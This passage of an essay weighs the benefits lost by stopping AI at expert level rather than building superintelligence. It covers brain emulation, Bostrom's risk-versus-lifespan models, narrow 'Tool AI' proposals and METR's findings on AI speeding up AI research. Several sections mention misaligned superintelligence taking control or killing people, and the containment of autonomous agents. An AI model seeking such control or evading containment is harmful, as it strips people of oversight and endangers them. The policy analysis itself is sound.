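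Scale is also an obstacle to scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the best electron microscopes. A human brain is about 3,000 times bigger and would need at least 120,000. Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, considers human brain maps a distant goal for this reason. He is developing a faster X-ray method, but so far it shows only the bodies of cells, not their fine branches.

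AI may sharply reduce the number of microscopes needed. *ZoomSEM* (2026) describes software that restores fine detail to coarse images and cuts scanning time roughly 256-fold, so about 500 microscopes would do the work of 120,000. The restored images closely matched real high-resolution ones. A close match may not be enough for an upload, though, because software that fills in what brain tissue usually looks like could erase unusual features of a person's brain that some of their memories might depend on.

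Computers can already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion simplified neurons that ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, at least 65 times slower than a real brain. Its builders had to guess the connections from coarse medical scans, so it did not copy any particular person's brain.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Mind uploading would require more than a map of the brain's wiring. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm C. elegans in 1986, and any laptop could simulate its 302 neurons, yet the models still reproduce only some of its behaviour.

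In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains why neuroscientists objected. The brain model sent simple commands such as "go forward" to a virtual body that other researchers had already programmed to walk and groom. A short script would have produced much the same video by making the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk.

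A brain scan shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't directly show how strongly each one responds or how the connections change when the animal learns. Hundreds of small signalling molecules also alter how neurons behave, and researchers can track only a few of them in a living brain. An upload made without this knowledge might keep old memories but be unable to form new ones.

Nobody knows how accurate the model would have to be. One commenter on the Eon article expected brains to tolerate a lot of error, since artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete or round off many of their connections. Another replied that a tiny dose of LSD changes the behaviour of the whole brain. They are describing different kinds of error. If a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs and the model gets each one wrong by a random 10 percent, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off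 by about 0.1 percent, but if the model makes every input 10 percent too strong, the total is off by 10 percent. A missing rule is likely to cause errors of the second kind.

### Could a better mind skip the experiments?

Kording and colleagues propose to learn the missing rules by measuring how pieces of living brain tissue respond to drugs or light, then scanning the same pieces. An AI trained on enough of these paired measurements and scans could predict how a neuron behaves from its structure. Researchers would need pairs for hundreds of types of synapse, but not for every synapse in a brain. Kording and colleagues say the field lacks this data rather than ideas.

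If they are right, superintelligence would help less than one might expect. Many different settings of a model can reproduce the same brain activity, and more recordings of the same kind don't show which settings are correct. A superintelligence might choose more revealing experiments or notice patterns in old data that experts had missed, but it would still need the measurements.

A large workforce could also do the experiments quickly, because neurons respond within milliseconds, many forms of learning take only minutes or hours to observe, and thousands of laboratories could study different cells at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A million AI copies working at ten times human speed would do as much work in a year as 500 people would in 20,000 years, though making use of that labor would require far more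 laboratories.

Researchers have already made some progress in understanding how brains learn. Januszewski and Jain report that researchers combined a map of part of a fish's brain with other data to explain how one of its circuits learns to predict sensations. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated from trends in computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience that emulation had a significant chance of arriving before 2064, if it is feasible at all. With an AI workforce to help, fifty years seems a reasonable guess. Achieving emulation in ten years might require superintelligence, or ten years might be too short for anyone to build the microscopes and finish the experiments.

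Scanning destroys the brain, but researchers could keep the scan and build a better model from it later if the first upload is faulty. A more serious worry is that a faulty emulation might suffer, if emulations can feel anything. That is a good reason to succeed with flies and mice first.

Someone who is dying now might not have to live until mind uploading is possible. Chemically preserved brain tissue lasts a very long time, so a brain could in principle be stored for decades until an AI workforce learns how to read it. Nobody yet knows whether today's methods preserve everything that matters for uploading.

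## What would be given up by stopping short of superintelligence?

Suppose a superintelligence would cure ageing by 2046 and a workforce of expert-level AIs would cure it by 2066. Stopping at expert level would then delay the cure by twenty years, and many people would die waiting for it. If no such workforce could ever find the cure, stopping would mean never getting it. How much risk people should accept to build superintelligence depends heavily on which of these is true.

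### Where to stop

People who want to stop short of superintelligence disagree about where to stop. Aguirre, who would stop earliest, wants governments to forbid AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to allow "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three and stays under human control. One of his examples is AlphaFold, which used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

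Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence, but his plan also gives up the AI workforce. He argues that medicine doesn't need a "server farm full of a million digital geniuses", because AI tools can help the millions of talented people we already have. Those people would still think at human speed, so projects that need many years of sequential thinking would remain slow. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and considers this a real drawback.

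Other supporters of narrow AI point out that most useful technology is specialised. Planes, for example, are useful even though they are no good for a trip to the supermarket. These supporters concede that a collection of narrow systems would achieve less than a safe superintelligence and might cost more to develop. The shortfall would probably be largest in work that is hard to split into narrow tasks, such as deciding what a research programme should try next.

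Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular assemblers, would go much further than Aguirre. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people want AI for the services it provides, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that no single service needs every ability. Separate systems could provide all of them, including developing new services. He sees no compelling practical reason to combine these abilities in one agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself.

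His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this arrangement to the way large organisations build spacecraft. Competing AI systems would propose plans and criticise each other's, people would choose among them, and specialised systems would carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets. Drexler expects these systems to become superintelligent and together outperform any group of experts, so his proposal still relies on superintelligence, though it avoids a superintelligent agent. It argues for a way to organise very capable AI and offers little evidence about what expert-level AI could do.

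### Getting the benefits another way

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, separates two goals that people often treat as one. One is to prevent AI from taking control away from people. The other is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. He describes three ways to achieve the first goal:

- Developers *solve* the alignment problem if they build superintelligent agents and can safely use their main abilities.
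- They *handle* it if they build such agents but can safely use them only for limited work, such as mathematics.
- They *avoid* it if they never build such agents.

Carlsmith suggests that people might get most of the benefits of superintelligence without building it, by using narrow systems, fast AI that is only somewhat better than humans, or people with enhanced minds. These routes might be slower or more expensive. He adds that the difference would matter less where progress is limited by something other than thinking, such as experiments or construction. Research on ageing is often limited in this way.

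Carlsmith uses the term "costly non-failure" for an outcome in which people stay safe but don't get the benefits, and he would accept one if necessary. The benefit he cares about most is help in handling the arrival of advanced AI, including making the next systems safe and improving cooperation between governments. He thinks AI well short of superintelligence might help enough to improve the situation greatly.

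### Bostrom's case for launching

Bostrom makes the best-known case that stopping would give up too much. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine changes radically.

His simplest model counts only people who are alive today. They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if a launch succeeds and their risk of death stays at that of a healthy young adult. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and the risk of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

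(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

The limit depends on how many years people would have left without superintelligence. If they had *L* years left instead of 40, it would be 1 − *L*/1,400. It would fall to 86 percent if an AI workforce extended the time they had left to 200 years, and to 29 percent at 1,000 years.

The choice is also rarely between now and never. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting then raises life expectancy as long as the current risk is above

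(*m* − 1/1,400) / (*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, or 1/*L*, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Risk at which to stop waiting, if research removes a tenth of it each year |
|---|---|---|
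| 40 | 97% | 19% |
| 200 | 86% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 0.3% |

Even with no progress in medicine, being able to wait cuts the acceptable risk from 97 percent to 19 percent. The lower figure depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which is a guess. If research removed only 1 percent of the risk each year, the acceptable risk would be 69 percent, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

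The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live, which means 2.5 percent of them die each year. The real figure is about 0.75 percent, since most people alive today are still far from old age. At that rate, waiting another year would be worthwhile if the risk were above about 6 percent. This threshold would rise as today's population aged.

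In Bostrom's more detailed versions, giving less weight to years in the distant future favours a later launch. At his standard discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years of undiscounted life and 40 years are worth about 18, so the now-or-never limit falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. A better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier one, as does giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor.

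He also expects safety research to go fastest once there is a finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until developers can build the system ("swift to harbor"), then pausing for some months or a few years ("slow to berth") before using it fully.

### Life extension without superintelligence

Bostrom works out what would change if a breakthrough let people live much longer without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. Some readers complained about the missing estimate, and his defenders replied that he does discuss the possibility.

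Bostrom says effective anti-ageing treatments could make the best date for launching superintelligence much later, even before anyone receives them. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because their risk of dying in those 50 years would be lower than their risk over ten years today.

But he doubts that weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach billions of people. He also finds that if death rates fell to their lowest level before the launch, the best pause would be only modestly longer. This is partly because he expects most safety progress to come early, and partly because a 3 percent discount rate makes people impatient even when they are not in danger of dying.

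The point about trials is reasonable, but it applies to superintelligence too. In Bostrom's simple model, death rates drop the moment a launch succeeds, as if the treatments were already tested and in every hospital. A fairer comparison would allow both kinds of AI time to develop a cure and measure how much sooner the superintelligence would finish.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the 8.3 billion alive. If a workforce would eventually find the same cure as a superintelligence, the superintelligence would save at most 62 million people for each year sooner it found the cure. Finding it twenty years sooner would save up to 1.2 billion people, about 15 percent of those alive. Launching the superintelligence would then save lives on average only if it added less than 15 percentage points to the risk that everyone dies.

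If people could never cure ageing without superintelligence, a risk of up to 97 percent would be acceptable under Bostrom's simplest model. If superintelligence would only bring the cure sooner, each year saved would justify at most about 0.75 percentage points of extra risk. The evidence on ageing makes the second case more likely, though nobody can rule out the first.

### Waiting, consent and future people

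Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy never to build superintelligence, but they want people to take the time to build it safely. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy and recommend ordinary medical research, narrow AI and preserving dying people's brains until medicine can revive them. They also expect a rushed superintelligence to kill the sick people it was supposed to save. If they are right that this is almost certain, the risk is above 97 percent, and launching is a bad choice even under Bostrom's simplest model.

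Bostrom replies that everyone dies anyway if nobody builds superintelligence, but that is true only if nothing else cures ageing. He also points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, which would make a launch somewhat less dangerous than his model assumes.

Supporters of waiting can also understate the harm it would do. Aguirre says people can wait until superintelligence is safe and "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards. But at today's death rate, nearly two billion people would die during a 30-year wait. Brain preservation might save some of them, but nobody has yet revived a preserved brain.

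In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and what people want. He thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

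Bostrom says he is leaving the interests of future people for later work and that his models don't by themselves support any policy. Haggstrom objects that politicians and company heads may act on the numbers anyway. The omission matters because, while people would die during a delay, extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

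### Would superintelligence deliver the benefits?

All these calculations assume that a safe superintelligence would do what its supporters hope. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophical essay, doubts this and criticises the proposal to build AI as fast as possible, despite the energy this uses, in the hope that a superintelligence will solve climate change. The harms are known and immediate, whereas nobody can explain how a better mind would produce the solution or whether it would come in time.

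The essay questions whether current methods can lead even to human-level AI, a doubt that is much less convincing now that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Its argument about cooperation is stronger. Problems such as climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them would require huge numbers of people and governments to act against their short-term interests. A solution has to work, be morally acceptable and arrive soon enough, and there may be no such solution for a superintelligence to find.

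Better technology can make cooperation easier, though. In 1987 countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it helped that companies could develop affordable substitutes. Cheaper clean energy could make cooperation on climate change easier too. Looking for it is engineering work that an AI workforce could take on, so this possibility gives little reason to think that addressing climate change requires superintelligence.

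### Can development stop at expert level?

An AI workforce that can do medical research can probably do AI research as well. Stopping at expert level might therefore only postpone superintelligence, because the workforce could help somebody build it.

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying the company and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

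The size of the speed-up is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main benchmark showed 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

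A doubling of speed is far from an explosion, but the systems that produced it were not yet a full expert-level workforce. Suppose getting from expert-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years at the pace of 2024 and 2025. It would take five years at twice that pace and one year at ten times that pace. A workforce of expert-level AI might need 25 to 50 years to stop people dying of old age. To get that benefit without superintelligence, people would have to keep the workforce away from AI research for many times longer than it would need to build superintelligence.

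Besides controlling where the workforce ran, they could have it refuse to do AI research. The boundary would be hard to draw, because medical researchers also train AI models, for example to predict which drugs will work. Drexler admits that his separate services would also make it easier to build the kind of agent he wants to avoid, and he expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then very capable AI services would help keep such agents under control.

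Developers could also notice the danger too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A halt at expert level would need a clearer threshold, and someone other than the developer to decide when a system had crossed it.

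Governments could still enforce a halt by controlling the chips that a workforce doing AI research needs for its experiments. But Bostrom warns that a temporary halt might become permanent and deprive people of superintelligence even after it could be safe. He also worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a halt, so that AI abilities would jump when it ended.

Aguirre's tools might be easier to control than a workforce, since they would leave more of the research to people. But he warns that pushing AI hard in one direction tends to strengthen it in others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. People would also wait longer for cures. By the count of lives above, waiting an extra decade is as bad as a 7.5 percent risk of everyone dying, so choosing tools over a workforce would be worth a decade's delay if it reduced that risk by more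 than 7.5 percentage points.
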